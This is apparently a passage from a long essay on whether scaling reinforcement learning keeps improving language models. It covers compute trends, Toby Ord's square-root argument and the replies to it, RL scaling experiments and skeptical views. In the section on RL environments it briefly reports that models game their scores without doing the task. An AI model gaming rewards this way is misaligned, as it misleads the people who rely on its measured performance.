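The first surprise was that compute for the largest training runs, which RL compute was catching up to, barely grew. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) estimates that GPT-5 took less compute to train than GPT-4.5, the large model OpenAI had released a few months earlier. Previous generations of GPT had each used about 100 times more compute than the last. If GPT-5 had followed that pattern, it would have needed about 10²⁷ FLOP for pre-training, according to Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*.

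Epoch AI explains the reversal with a rough example. Suppose GPT-4.5 took $200 million of pre-training and $2 million of post-training, the stage that includes RL. With the new reasoning methods, the same $2 million of post-training could bring a model with $20 million of pre-training to the same level. So it made sense for OpenAI to focus on RL with a smaller model. It could have applied the same methods to a model of GPT-4.5's size, but that would have required more experiments and more problems to train on than it had, at a time when Anthropic's models were beating its own at coding.

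Measurements that the labs published in late 2026 support this account. They concern pre-training loss, which measures how badly a base model predicts text it has not seen, so lower is better. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, points out that the loss does not depend on the RL stage. Comparing it with a model's final ability therefore helps to separate the two stages. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, did this with the AECI, his company's index of general capability. The Japanese site oaoage, in *Anthropic の研究* (2026), lists these values:

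| Model | Pre-training loss | AECI |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.876 | 137 |

o1 and o3 improved greatly on GPT-4o with almost no change in loss, while GPT-4.5, with much better pre-training, ended up below both. Three Claude Sonnet models show the same pattern, with nearly equal losses and scores of 130, 133 and 140. Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026) cautions that the AECI scores come from tests with differing settings, so small differences may not mean much. The gap of 22 points between GPT-4o and o3 is harder to dismiss.

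Anthropic also disclosed that most of the Claude models it released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took less than 10²⁶ FLOP to train. That figure includes RL, according to a clarification from the company cited in *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026). The RL stage of any of those models was therefore at most about 170 times the size of R1's. At a tenfold increase every four months, RL would have gone from R1's level to that limit in nine months and grown a millionfold in two years. For these models at least, the early growth rate cannot have lasted, as You predicted.

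We can't tell from the disclosure whether RL has caught up with pre-training, because the total covers both. The clearest reported case of RL overtaking pre-training comes from Cursor, a company that makes programming tools. Digital Applied's *Post-Training Is the Moat* (2026) reports that Cursor used more compute on RL for its Composer 1.5 model than was used to pre-train the base model. But Cursor had increased RL twentyfold on an unchanged base model, and RL will overtake pre-training sooner at a company that keeps the same base model than at one that keeps building larger ones.

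The evidence is less direct for the leading labs. Kourabi and Patel (2026), writing for the research firm SemiAnalysis, attributed the major gains of the preceding months to more RL compute. In November, *Pushing Frontiers in Open Language Model Post-Training* (Lambert, 2026) compared the resources needed for frontier post-training with those needed for pre-training at the start of 2023, when pre-training was moving out of reach for most researchers. Compute for the two stages has probably converged, or come close, at some of these labs, but no published split confirms it.

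Meanwhile, pre-training started to improve faster again. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra and Denain (2026) analysed OpenAI's figures for 13 base models. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until early 2026, then roughly seven times faster, by about 0.156 a year. Neither You's calculation nor Amodei's essay predicted this. Labs may have returned to pre-training once RL began to need much more compute, but more efficient algorithms could also explain the change. Kaplan attributes Claude's modest use of compute to rapid algorithmic progress.

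Outside estimates of the compute used to train individual models deserve little confidence. Vladimir Nesov had put Anthropic's Opus 4 models at about 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP, but concluded in a reply to backslashN that some of them had probably used less than a third of that. He now uses about 3 × 10²⁶ as a working figure for the larger Fable 5, and guesses 1.5 × 10²⁷ for a still larger model whose pre-training Anthropic has delayed until January 2027. If the last guess is right, frontier training compute will have grown about fifteenfold in the two years since Grok-3, close to the fourfold yearly rate that You assumed.

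### What limits the next increase

Labs could already train much larger models than they do. The figure in *Today's largest data center can do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs* (Lee, 2025) is per month. GPT-4 took about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP by the usual outside estimate, so that data center could have completed a 10²⁶ FLOP run in about a week. Lee expects the largest site at the end of 2027 to manage more than 225 GPT-4-sized runs a month. But labs also need chips to serve customers and test ideas, which leaves fewer for training.

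The labs can also take a larger share of the world's chips, up to a point. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used around 10% to 15% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, and the five best-resourced developers together probably used less than half. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* puts growth in compute spending at fourfold a year for Anthropic and threefold for OpenAI, while worldwide capacity, judging by chip sales, grew 2.6-fold in a year. If the leading labs together held 40% of the supply, and their compute grew fourfold a year while the supply grew 2.6-fold, they would need all of it after about two years. After that, their compute could grow only as fast as chip factories expanded the supply.

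Electricity and money set a more distant limit. A training run of 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP, just over three tenfold steps above 10²⁶, would need about 30,000 racks of the system Nvidia planned for 2027, running for four months. At 600 kilowatts each, the racks would draw 18 gigawatts, about the output of 18 large nuclear reactors. Building the whole system would cost $360 billion, by one outside estimate. Even a lab that could raise the money could not keep increasing its compute tenfold for much longer.

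RL also needs problems of suitable difficulty. R1-Zero could learn nothing from a question it always answered correctly or always got wrong, so as a model masters old problems, the lab has to find harder ones. R1-Zero's training had room for about 333,000 questions, counting repeats. With a thousand times the compute and answers of the same length, it would have room for 333 million. Longer tasks would reduce that number because each attempt uses more compute, but they are also harder to write and grade.

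Labs have started to buy such tasks on a large scale as RL environments. These are simulated settings where a model can act and a program or another model scores the result. For *An FAQ on Reinforcement Learning Environments*, Barber and Denain interviewed 18 people at labs and at companies that build environments. The first environments covered mathematics and coding, and demand is growing for ones that cover office work, such as filing reports and handling spreadsheets. A common worry was that models find ways to get a high score without doing the task, so builders have to revise each environment repeatedly. Interviewees also found it hard to maintain quality while managing more task builders. Barber and Denain cite a report by The Information that Anthropic had discussed spending more than $1 billion on environments over a year, about a thousand times the estimated compute cost of R1's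 whole RL stage.

Experiments cost even more. According to Epoch AI, OpenAI used most of its compute in 2024 for experiments, rather than for final training runs or serving customers. Final runs also took a minority of research compute at MiniMax and Z.ai, two smaller Chinese companies whose spending Epoch AI examined. OpenAI's research compute bill was on course to rise from about $5 billion in 2024 to $9 billion in 2025, when it released a flagship model with a smaller final run than its predecessor's. Scaling RL on a large model requires testing problems, rewards and settings on large models too, so the cost of experiments tends to grow with the final run.

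Labs may also decide to hold back. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, released the company's loss figures in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026) to support common safety standards. As Kaplan describes the proposal, labs would agree on limits based partly on pre-training loss, and would not cross a limit until they could understand and monitor their models well enough. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) reports Anthropic's objection that a limit on pre-training would give labs a reason to get more out of RL, which has its own safety problems.

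## The case that reinforcement learning returns little per unit of compute

The forecast of fast, steady gains assumes that each tenfold increase in RL compute brings a worthwhile improvement. In October 2025, Toby Ord argued that the improvement is surprisingly small. Using charts published by OpenAI, he concluded that RL had seemed cost-effective only because labs started with so little of it that large increases were inexpensive, and that this would soon cease to be true. If he is right, a successor to o1 trained with vastly more RL would be only modestly better and extremely expensive.

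### Two slopes

The argument begins with the two AIME plots on o1's launch page. OpenAI left the numbers off the compute axes, but Ord judged that each axis spans a factor of almost exactly 100. *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?*, a later version of the essay, includes a copy of the plots with the relative amounts of compute marked, and these confirm his estimate.

Over that range, more inference compute takes o1 from about 20% to about 80%, while more RL compute takes it from about 33% to about 66%. A tenfold increase is therefore worth about 30 points when the compute goes into longer thinking and about 16.5 when it goes into RL. On a logarithmic axis, half the slope means twice as many orders of magnitude for the same gain. Going from 20% to 80% takes a hundredfold increase in inference compute but, by Ord's estimate, a ten-thousandfold increase in RL compute. His rule of thumb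 amounts to a square root:

equivalent increase in inference compute ≈ √(increase in RL compute)

Ten times as much RL is worth about three times as much thinking, and 10,000 times as much is worth 100 times.

Small differences in reading the plots change the estimate a lot. If accuracy rises 33 points per hundredfold increase in compute, going from 20% to 80% takes about 4,300 times as much compute (3.6 orders of magnitude) instead of 10,000 times. But a plot in OpenAI's launch video for o3 gives Ord some support. It shows accuracy on another version of the AIME rising from about 26% to 88% over four orders of magnitude of RL compute, or 15.5 points per tenfold increase. The first three orders of magnitude come from o1's training and the fourth from o3's.

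Ord also compared how many tokens models need to reach the same score. o1 needs about three times as many as o3, which had ten times o1's RL compute, as the rule predicts. o3 needs about three times as many as GPT-5 on GPQA Diamond and on SWE-bench, a test of fixing bugs in real software. That would fit the rule if GPT-5 had ten times o3's RL compute, but OpenAI has not said that it did, so this second comparison adds little evidence.

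Ord's evidence for the inference slope is broader than his evidence for RL, which consists of curves from one company on one contest. Scores rose at the same inference rate for Anthropic's first reasoning model, Claude Sonnet 3.7, on an AIME test and for several OpenAI models on the visual puzzles of ARC-AGI-1. Ord acknowledges that some models improve more slowly on some tests, or level off below 80%. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026), a reply to Ord, objects that he read the slopes from few points and that scaling trends often depend on details outsiders cannot see.

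### From a slope to a factor of a million

Ord then asked how much RL it would take to match one step in the GPT series. His estimate has three links:

1. Each step from GPT-1 to GPT-4 multiplied pre-training compute by about 100.
2. Matching a hundredfold increase in training takes roughly 1,000 times as much inference. Ord took this figure from Jones's work on board games and from a 2023 analysis by Pablo Villalobos and David Atkinson of Epoch AI.
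3. By the square-root rule, matching 1,000 times as much inference takes 1,000² = 1,000,000 times as much RL.

A millionfold increase in training compute is out of reach. xAI trained Grok 4 on 200,000 chips, and Ord estimates that such an increase would mean replacing every chip with five data centres of 200,000 chips each, then running them on five years' worth of the world's electricity.

The second link is the weakest. Jones found that ten times as much training reduced the search needed by a factor of about 15. A hundredfold increase would therefore reduce it by a factor of about 225, well short of 1,000. The third link then squares the difference. It also extends a rule that Ord checked over four orders of magnitude, on a contest with a maximum score, to six orders of magnitude of general ability. The table shows how much the answer depends on these choices.

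| Assumptions | RL increase that matches 100 times more pre-training |
|---|---|
| Ord's: 1,000 times more inference, RL half as steep | 1,000,000 |
| 1,000 times more inference, slopes as read from o1's plots | about 285,000 |
| Jones's rate for Hex, RL half as steep | about 51,000 |
| 1,000 times more inference, RL as steep as inference | 1,000 |

Ord called his figure an educated guess, and in a comment under the essay he used 100,000 instead. Which of the first three rows is right hardly affects his conclusion, because no lab could afford the compute in any of them. The last row calls for a thousandfold increase over the largest runs of 2025, which is at the edge of what electricity and money might allow. Whether such a scale-up is feasible therefore depends largely on whether better methods can make the RL line steeper.

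### Why the line might be shallow

Ord connected the poor returns to how little a model learns from each attempt. In pre-training, every token in the text provides a correction, whereas in RL on verifiable tasks, the model may write thousands of tokens and then receive a single reward. Ord had estimated that RL yields less than a ten-thousandth as much information per FLOP as pre-training.

One commenter pointed out that a constant inefficiency cannot explain a shallow slope. If RL always needs 10,000 times as much compute as pre-training for the same result, its curve on a logarithmic compute axis is shifted to the right but climbs just as steeply. The slope is lower only if RL becomes less efficient as training goes on.

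The commenter offered a few reasons why reinforcement learning might return little per unit of compute. A reward carries less information as the model's success rate approaches 100%. A problem that the model gets right half the time provides one bit on average, compared with about 0.47 bits at 90% and 0.08 at 99%. But pre-training has a similar problem, so this may not explain the difference. A model can also overfit, improving on its training problems but not on the benchmark, though more varied problems would help with that. The clearest candidate is that each reward has to cover more tokens as answers grow longer.

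Ord accepted that his explanation had the wrong mathematical form and tried to calculate how much answer length could explain. In DeepSeek's R1-Zero, answer length grew roughly linearly, from about 500 tokens to about 9,000 over 8,000 training steps. If answer length grows in proportion to the number of steps, total compute grows with the square of that number, so a hundredfold increase in compute allows only ten times as many steps. If ability rises with the logarithm of the number of steps, RL then needs twice as many orders of magnitude of compute for the same improvement as it would with answers of constant length.

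That would mean RL needs two orders of magnitude more compute for each order of magnitude of pre-training, whereas Ord's millionfold estimate implies three. The commenter guessed that the true figure was between 1.5 and 2, so a GPT-sized step would take 1,000 to 10,000 times as much RL compute. He also expected the gap to narrow as labs spent more on good problems. Adding compute was at first cheaper for them than adding data, but that changes once the compute becomes expensive.

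### When RL stops being cheap

Poor returns did not matter while RL was a tiny share of training compute. Once RL uses as much compute as pre-training, the next tenfold increase in RL multiplies the total by 5.5. By Ord's rule, that increase brings no more benefit than the earlier ones, each equivalent to having the model do about three times as much thinking.

Suppose a lab spends $100 million on pre-training a model and expects to spend $300 million on running it. Ten times as much RL would let the model reach the same scores with a third of the tokens, saving $200 million. Increasing RL spending from $10 million to $100 million would cost $90 million, less than it saves. Increasing it again to $1 billion would cost $900 million, so the lab would also need customers willing to pay much more for a better model.

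The best public sign that a leading lab was using as much compute for RL as for pre-training came from xAI. Its launch video for Grok 4, in July 2025, included a chart of the compute used to train recent Grok models, and for Grok 4 the amounts for pre-training and RL appear about equal. The chart has no numbers, so it is weak evidence about xAI and weaker evidence about the industry. Ord thought that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic had not yet used quite as much compute for RL as for pre-training but were probably close. He estimated that labs had already increased RL compute about a millionfold while at most doubling their total training compute. Another millionfold increase would multiply the total by roughly a million.

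### Longer thinking and its ceiling

The essay's other main claim is that RL helps mostly by making longer thinking useful. Ord compared Claude Sonnet 3.7, a reasoning model, with Sonnet 3.6, the ordinary model that Anthropic probably built it from. At the same answer length, Sonnet 3.7 was only somewhat better. Most of its advantage came from chains of thought about 30 times as long. Those extra tokens cost money each time the model is used, so the total cost grows with the number of customers.

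Daniel Kokotajlo, a forecaster who co-wrote the scenario *AI 2027*, replied that this misses the reason for doing RL. He granted that a lab should not use RL for something an existing model can already do by thinking longer. But he argued that every model's performance eventually levels off however long it thinks, and that RL raises that level. He asked whether Ord really expected an early version of Grok 4, if allowed 100 times as much inference, to match the final version, which had perhaps 10,000 times as much RL. The square-root rule implies that it should.

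Ord replied that he had never denied that RL makes longer thinking useful. He said this was most of what RL did, but that the longer thinking still takes compute. That is a fair point about compute, but it leaves a problem for the square-root rule, because an exchange rate between RL and inference holds only where both can reach the same score. In January 2025, Ord had written for Forethought that a higher ceiling would be one form of substantial progress in inference scaling. His example was a method that levels off at 80% on a test where earlier methods stopped at 40%. He was less impressed by methods that only reached the old scores with less compute.

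The two then argued about who would pay. Kokotajlo thought the next three orders of magnitude of RL would bring at least as much as the previous three, because they would let models complete longer tasks. He thought people would pay much more for those tasks, and expected the cost to stay below that of hiring a person. Ord replied that many consumers pay about $1 a day for AI, and that a GPT-sized step through inference alone would raise that to about $1,000. He thought most people would pay no more than about $10 a day, or perhaps $30 if AI mattered as much to them as a car. He allowed that businesses might pay more for work such as coding, but doubted they would pay 100 or 1,000 times as much for the same number of queries.

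Prices also fall. Epoch AI reports that in April 2025, o4-mini needed about 43 million tokens to solve roughly 27% of FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems. In December, GPT-5.2 needed about 5 million to solve the same share. Each token cost more, but the total cost still fell about threefold in eight months. Epoch AI roughly estimates that the price of a given level of ability generally falls five to ten times a year. At that rate, something 1,000 times too expensive becomes affordable in three to four and a half years. Ord had assumed that efficiency improves by about half an order of magnitude a year, which would take six years.

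Prices are falling partly because of distillation, in which a lab trains a smaller model on a stronger model's reasoning. Several people have raised this against Ord, since money spent on long thinking can then improve the next model, as in Gwern's bootstrapping loop. This is a good objection, but Epoch AI says heavily distilled models seem more brittle and do disproportionately well on benchmarks, so some of the measured fall in cost may not carry over to ordinary work. Epoch AI also accepts much of Ord's case. It agrees that inference is often the more efficient use of compute for tasks a model can already solve with more thinking, and that new and harder tasks tend to need long outputs.

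### What controlled experiments found

OpenAI's plots cannot show whether a shallow line reflects RL itself or the way OpenAI ran it in 2024. The same month as Ord's essay, Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), a group mostly at Meta and several universities, published experiments that deliberately varied the method in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*. They used more than 400,000 GPU-hours (one GPU-hour is one AI chip running for an hour), mainly to train a small model, with 8 billion parameters, on mathematics problems. Every 100 training steps, they tested it on 1,000 problems kept out of training, with 16 attempts at each.

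They found that the results follow an S-shaped curve, or sigmoid:

R_C − R₀ = (A − R₀) × 1 / (1 + (C_mid / C)^B)

C is the RL compute used so far, and R_C is the share of attempts that succeed after that much compute. R₀ is the success rate at the start, and A is the ceiling it approaches with unlimited compute. C_mid is the compute at which the success rate is halfway between R₀ and A, and B sets how quickly the success rate climbs.

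Suppose a model has a starting success rate of 20%, a ceiling of 60%, a midpoint at 1,000 GPU-hours and a B of 1. Its success rate is 24% after 100 GPU-hours, 40% after 1,000, 56% after 10,000 and just under 60% after 100,000. The first two tenfold increases each add about 16 points, and the last adds about three. Someone who saw only the first three results would draw a straight line through them. Ord assumed that OpenAI's plots likewise show the middle of an S-curve.

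Some choices raised the ceiling. Calculating the last layer of the network more precisely raised it from 0.52 to 0.61. This helped because the chips that generate attempts and the chips that train on them run different code, so they assign slightly different probabilities to the same token, and RL is sensitive to the difference. Changing the loss, the formula that turns rewards into adjustments, also raised the ceiling considerably, and so did larger batches of problems. Letting the model write up to about 32,000 tokens instead of 14,000 slowed its progress at first but led to better results in the end. A larger model, Meta's Llama 4 Scout, had a much higher ceiling and surpassed the smaller model's results with a sixth of its RL compute.

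Other choices, such as how to average the loss, scale the advantages and keep chips from sitting idle while others finished, mostly changed how fast the model approached the ceiling. But whether a choice raises the ceiling depends on the rest of the recipe. When Khatri and colleagues combined the best settings into a recipe they called ScaleRL, then reversed one setting at a time, the ceiling barely moved in most cases. With the other settings in place, even the precision fix made little difference to the small model, although it still helped Scout.

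Once a recipe was stable, results at lower compute predicted results at higher compute well. A curve fitted to the first 50,000 GPU-hours of the longest run closely matched the results up to 100,000. For Scout, a fit to 16,000 GPU-hours held up to 45,000. Three repeats of the same training run gave ceilings within about 0.02 of each other. But these predictions extend compute by a factor of only two or three, while the argument about o1's successors concerns factors of ten to a million.

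Epoch AI cites the study against Ord because ScaleRL's curve is more than twice as steep as that of GRPO, the algorithm behind DeepSeek's R1. If OpenAI and its rivals have improved their methods as much since o1, RL's curve would be about as steep as inference's, and a GPT-sized step would take roughly a thousandfold increase in compute instead of a millionfold one. The companies had little reason to work hard on RL's efficiency in 2024, when it cost them almost nothing. But a curve can be steeper because its ceiling is higher or because it climbs faster, since the slope at the midpoint is proportional to (A − R₀) × B. The experiments also used far less compute than o1 or o3, as Epoch AI concedes.

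The formula also helps with Kokotajlo's objection. When a fixed model trains on a fixed set of problems, the formula predicts that performance will approach a ceiling as compute increases, consistent with Ord's pessimism. A larger model or longer answers raise that ceiling, so a lab that increases these along with RL compute can keep improving performance. Both cost money, and longer answers raise the running costs that worried Ord.

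### How to divide a larger budget

A lab with ten times as much RL compute also has to decide how to use it. Cheng, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *IsoCompute Playbook*, studied this with about 120,000 hours on Nvidia H200 chips and three small open models. They measured compute by the number of attempts a model makes in training:

C = B_p × n × M

B_p is the number of problems in each training step, n is the number of attempts at each problem, and M is the number of steps. Doubling any one of them doubles the compute required, but each has a different effect on training.

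The best number of attempts per problem rose with the compute budget. Runs with few attempts improved quickly and then levelled off, while runs with many started slowly and kept improving for longer. On problems the starting model could solve 30% to 60% of the time, the extra attempts mainly made it more reliable. On hard problems, which the starting model solved at most once in 16 attempts on average, they helped it find rare solutions. If a model succeeds once in 100 attempts, 16 attempts will include a success only 15% of the time, so the model usually learns nothing from the problem. With 512 attempts, the chance of at least one success is over 99%.

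This suggests that Ord's slope may be somewhat too pessimistic. The points on OpenAI's RL plots probably come from successive stages of training. If OpenAI kept the number of attempts constant, the line shows what a lab gains by training longer with the same settings, and a lab that redesigned the whole run for a larger budget might gain more.

Cheng and colleagues tried up to 2,048 attempts per problem, but going beyond 512 brought no further improvement, and on hard problems the best number of attempts stopped rising earlier. They argue that such a limit is expected when the model and the set of problems are fixed, much as enlarging a network stops helping in ordinary training without new data. The limit varied with the model and the problems, so the figure of 512 doesn't show how many attempts a frontier lab should use.

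### What a smooth curve means for a jump

On a curve like ScaleRL's, more compute never produces a sudden leap. Performance rises fastest around the midpoint and more slowly after it, so a lab past the midpoint should expect less from each further tenfold increase in compute. This is evidence against a threshold in RL compute itself. A model can still score far above trend if the lab changes something that moves the curve. The precision fix, for example, raised the ceiling by nine points without adding compute. If a release included several such fixes, outsiders could mistake their effect for the effect of scale.

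A new kind of ability could also emerge while the curves stay smooth. The success rate in these experiments is an average over 1,000 problems. If the model learned each problem abruptly but at a different time, the average would still rise smoothly. Small improvements can also have large effects on long tasks. Suppose a job takes 100 steps and fails if any step goes wrong. A model that gets each step right 95% of the time completes the job about 0.6% of the time. At 99% per step it succeeds 37% of the time, and at 99.9% about 90%. Slow progress near the top of a single-step accuracy curve could therefore make a useless model useful for the whole job.

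The midpoint of the curve also matters, because a model far below it for some kind of task makes almost no visible progress for a while, then improves quickly. AIME results cannot show where that midpoint lies for a task that takes weeks, or whether RL would reach it at an affordable cost. Khatri and colleagues found that gains on their held-out problems went along with gains on the AIME, but both consist of mathematics problems with answers a computer can check, so the finding does not show how far the skill carries over to other work.

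None of these curves describes self-sustaining acceleration, because the training method stays the same along each curve. If an AI kept finding better training methods, its successors would follow new curves.

### How Ord's forecast has changed

Ord has softened his conclusion since October 2025. In the original essay, he expected perhaps one more jump in reasoning ability from another tenfold increase in RL, and then the end of cheap scaling. In the later version, he allows for "another jump or two" from a tenfold or hundredfold increase. He also now writes that we may be losing the ability to turn more compute into more intelligence, rather than that we "may have lost" it.

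He gave his reasons in Tremlett and Ord's online *The Scaling Series Discussion Thread* in February 2026. He thought leading labs could probably increase RL about tenfold before it matched pre-training, and tenfold again after that, since OpenAI had already shown with GPT-4.5 that it could afford a run ten times larger. He expected compute's contribution to AI progress to fall by roughly half, though not by the same amount at every point. He also accepted that a new method might take over when the current ones stop producing gains, which would make long-term progress a series of stacked S-curves.

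Ord did not expect labs to abandon RL. He suggested that they might divide compute between pre-training, RL and inference in a ratio of perhaps 3 to 1 to 2. His earlier exchange rates imply the same ratio. If a GPT-sized step takes 100 times more pre-training, 1,000 times more inference or 1,000,000 times more RL, then a tenfold increase in each gives 1/2, 1/3 and 1/6 of a step, respectively. When returns are logarithmic, the best split of compute is proportional to those fractions. A lab that uses as much compute for RL as for pre-training is already well above RL's share. One commenter on the original essay argued that this may still make sense, because RL can teach skills that a model cannot learn from existing text, and good text is running out.

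Ord was asked whether steady progress through 2026 would count against his view. He said he expected only a little slowing that year and appreciable slowing from 2027. He added that the slowing might not show up in measurements of how long a task a model can complete, because labs can keep raising those results by spending more on inference and the measurements do not adjust for the cost. His forecast is therefore hard to test before 2027. Despite his doubts about RL, Ord puts even odds in *Broad Timelines* on AI with civilisation-changing effects by 2038 and thinks it could come within a few years.

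Ord also thought that benchmark scores understated the weaknesses of the RL approach. RL improves the abilities that a lab can check automatically and cares enough about to train for. Benchmark scores are therefore a worse guide to a model's other abilities than they were before reasoning models.

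## The case that scaling leaves essential abilities missing

Ord's argument concerns how much each improvement costs. A more pessimistic view is that some of the abilities AGI needs would be missing however much was spent on scaling, because neither pre-training nor reinforcement learning produces them. People who hold this view most often mention learning from experience, judging work that no program can check, and asking good questions. If they are right, a much larger o1 would be far better at the kinds of problems it was trained on, but AGI would still require a different idea.

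### The bear case of 2025

In *A Bear Case* (March 2025), Thane Ruthenis, who writes about AI risk, expected that no known way of improving language models would be enough for AGI. Larger base models would keep getting better at predicting text, but these gains would have less and less to do with how useful the models were. GPT-5 would improve on GPT-4.5 by less than GPT-4.5 had improved on GPT-4, and its successors up to GPT-6 would bring "meaningless benchmark jumps". RL would make models reliable in fixed settings, but they would fail outside them, and the skills they gained would not extend far beyond tasks whose results are easy to check.

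The argument rests on how uneven the models' abilities were. Ruthenis argued that a model could do one task and fail at a very similar one, even when any person who could do the first could also do the second. This was a reply to people who excused the unevenness by saying that humans have weak subjects too. The models therefore seemed competent only at problems whose solutions were in the training data, and at others very close to them. On this view, more training adds to the problems a model can solve without producing general ability.

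On this account, models seem more capable than they are partly because users do some of the thinking. If a model offers eight research ideas and a scientist picks the good one, the scientist has supplied only three bits of information, the equivalent of three yes-or-no choices. But a model that cannot make that selection itself cannot work alone. Ruthenis thought this gap had looked easy to close since GPT-3.5 but had not closed. Models would do even worse on long projects, because they would have to stay on course after the situation had stopped resembling anything they had memorised.

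Ruthenis made an exception only for the case where AI solved mathematics, because the consequences would be hard to estimate and might invalidate the other predictions. Otherwise, AGI would probably come from a new approach, most likely in the 2030s.

### Chollet's definition and the AAAI survey

François Chollet, the AI researcher who created the ARC tests and co-founded ARC Prize, argued in *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019) that intelligence is how efficiently a system learns new skills, and that skill alone is poor evidence of it. By this definition, someone who plays decent chess after ten games has shown more intelligence than a program that needed a million to reach the same level. The ARC tests therefore use puzzles that are easy for people but unfamiliar to the model. When o3 did well on the first version in December 2024, Chollet called it a real advance in adapting to new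 tasks, but he did not think it was AGI because it still failed some very easy puzzles.

The third version, ARC-AGI-3, consists of small turn-based games without instructions, so the player has to work out both the rules and the goal. ARC Prize tested about 500 members of the public and recorded how many actions they needed. It expected that AI might solve the games but would still need far more actions to explore them than people did.

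That expectation was wrong. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that Astra used fewer actions than the median person on 96% of levels. It scored up to 99.9% when it could keep its hidden reasoning from one request to the next, and 62.7% when it could carry forward only the notes it chose to write. In those notes, Astra recorded the games' rules and its planned moves in its own compact shorthand, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that it was retrieving memorised solutions.

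ARC Prize calls Astra a "step-function change" but does not claim that it is AGI, because the games have fixed rules and closed goals, unlike most of the real world. Chollet reviewed ARC Prize's post before publication, so it is probably a fair guide to his current position. The definition has not changed, but the remaining gap is now in open-ended work. ARC Prize said when it launched the test that a perfect score would not prove AGI, so this caveat is not new. Still, if people respond to each passed test with a harder one, their position is difficult to refute unless they say in advance which result would be enough.

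Many researchers doubted that scaling would be enough. The Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), a scientific society, surveyed the field for a report it published in March 2025. Of 475 respondents, most of them academics, 76% thought that scaling up current approaches was unlikely or very unlikely to yield AGI. This result is little help in choosing between arguments. Someone who regarded o1's training as a new approach could have given the same answer and still expected o1's successors to reach AGI.

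### Whether RL adds reasoning

Some of the doubt can be tested by experiment. R1-Zero could learn only from questions it sometimes got right, so RL might just make a model reliable at things it could already do with luck. Researchers examine this with a measure called pass@k, the chance that at least one of *k* attempts at a problem is correct. If each attempt succeeds with probability *p*, then

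pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

and a model's score on a test is the average over all the problems.

Suppose a test has two problems. A base model solves the first in 30% of attempts and the second in 2%. After RL, it solves the first in 90% of attempts but never solves the second.

| Attempts allowed | Base model | After RL |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 16% | 45% |
| 10 | 58% | 50% |
| 256 | over 99% | 50% |

When the model gets one attempt at each problem, RL appears to have nearly tripled its ability, but 256 attempts at each show that it has become more reliable on one problem and can no longer solve the other.

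Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) found this pattern in real models. In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs Beyond the Base Model?*, they compared base models with RL-trained versions in mathematics, programming and visual reasoning. The RL-trained versions did better with one attempt per problem, but the base models overtook them when both had many attempts. Six RL algorithms gave similar results. By contrast, training a model on a stronger model's reasoning extended the range of problems it could solve.

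Guessing complicates the comparison because answers on the AIME are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so a program that guesses at random 256 times has a 23% chance of getting the right one. Yue and colleagues read the reasoning behind correct answers to some of the hardest problems and found that much of it was valid. They also found the same reversal in programming, where a lucky guess seldom passes a set of software tests. But when Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025) had another model check the reasoning as well as the answer, the RL-trained model they studied stayed ahead of its base model on the AIME however many attempts they allowed.

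Another reply was that the RL runs had been too short and too narrow. In *ProRL* (2025), Liu, Diao and colleagues at Nvidia trained a small model for more than 2,000 steps on about 136,000 problems in mathematics, code, science, logic puzzles and instruction-following. On some puzzles the starting model failed every attempt, while the trained one almost always succeeded. Presumably it had learned on easier puzzles of the same kind. The gains were largest where the starting model was weakest. On some mathematics tests that the starting model already handled well, the trained model did little or no better when both were allowed many attempts.

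*The Invisible Leash* (2025), whose authors include two of the ProRL group, found that when models were allowed many attempts, RL had generally made them lose more solvable problems than they gained. But an experiment by Yuan and colleagues (2025) shows that RL can teach something new. They invented simple operations on strings of text, taught a model each one separately, and then used RL on problems that combined two of them. The model learned to combine three or more, which it did not learn from ordinary training on worked examples.

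So RL can build new skills out of old ones, though typical runs in 2025 mostly improved reliability and sometimes narrowed the range of problems a model could solve. This supports the skeptical case less than it first appears to, because all these experiments used fairly small models and a single round of RL. A lab can train its next base model on the solutions that the last round found, and Yue and colleagues' results suggest that this widens the range of problems the model can solve. Greater reliability also gives a model new abilities on long tasks, where a single wrong step can ruin the result.

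### What the mathematics of 2026 refutes

The strongest evidence against this case came from mathematics. In May 2026 an OpenAI model disproved the Erdős unit distance conjecture, which concerns how many pairs in a set of points on a plane can be exactly one unit apart. The Navier–Stokes solution followed in September. OpenAI released 706 significant results at once in October, and the proof of the Riemann hypothesis came in November.

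Forecasters did not expect this pace. Williams reports that superforecasters, people with strong records in forecasting contests, gave a 10% chance that AI would solve another Millennium Prize problem by the end of the year. Terence Tao, a leading mathematician, had speculated that an AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis might come in 2050.

These results refute the claim that language models can solve only problems whose solutions are in their training data, because nobody had solved these problems before. A defender could reply that each proof consists of familiar steps and is therefore close to known work. But if even the most famous open problem in mathematics counts as close to known work, the theory no longer rules out much.

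The results are less decisive about originality. Tao said in March that mathematicians prize the Riemann hypothesis partly because they are fairly sure a proof needs a new type of mathematics or a new connection between distant areas. If he was right, the proof contains such an idea, but mathematicians have not yet identified it because the proof is long and rough. Alpöge also steered the search, so any new idea may be partly his.

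Explaining the proof went much worse than producing it. *AI Just Cracked the Hardest Problem in Mathematics. It Will Change Everything* (Romero, 2026) reports that Alpöge tried to produce a readable version, but it passed 250,000 pages and he called it an "unreadable travesty of slop". Lean cannot test whether a reader will understand an argument. If scaling leaves essential abilities missing, one would expect a model to fail here, even if mathematicians later find that no short explanation exists.

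### Asking good questions

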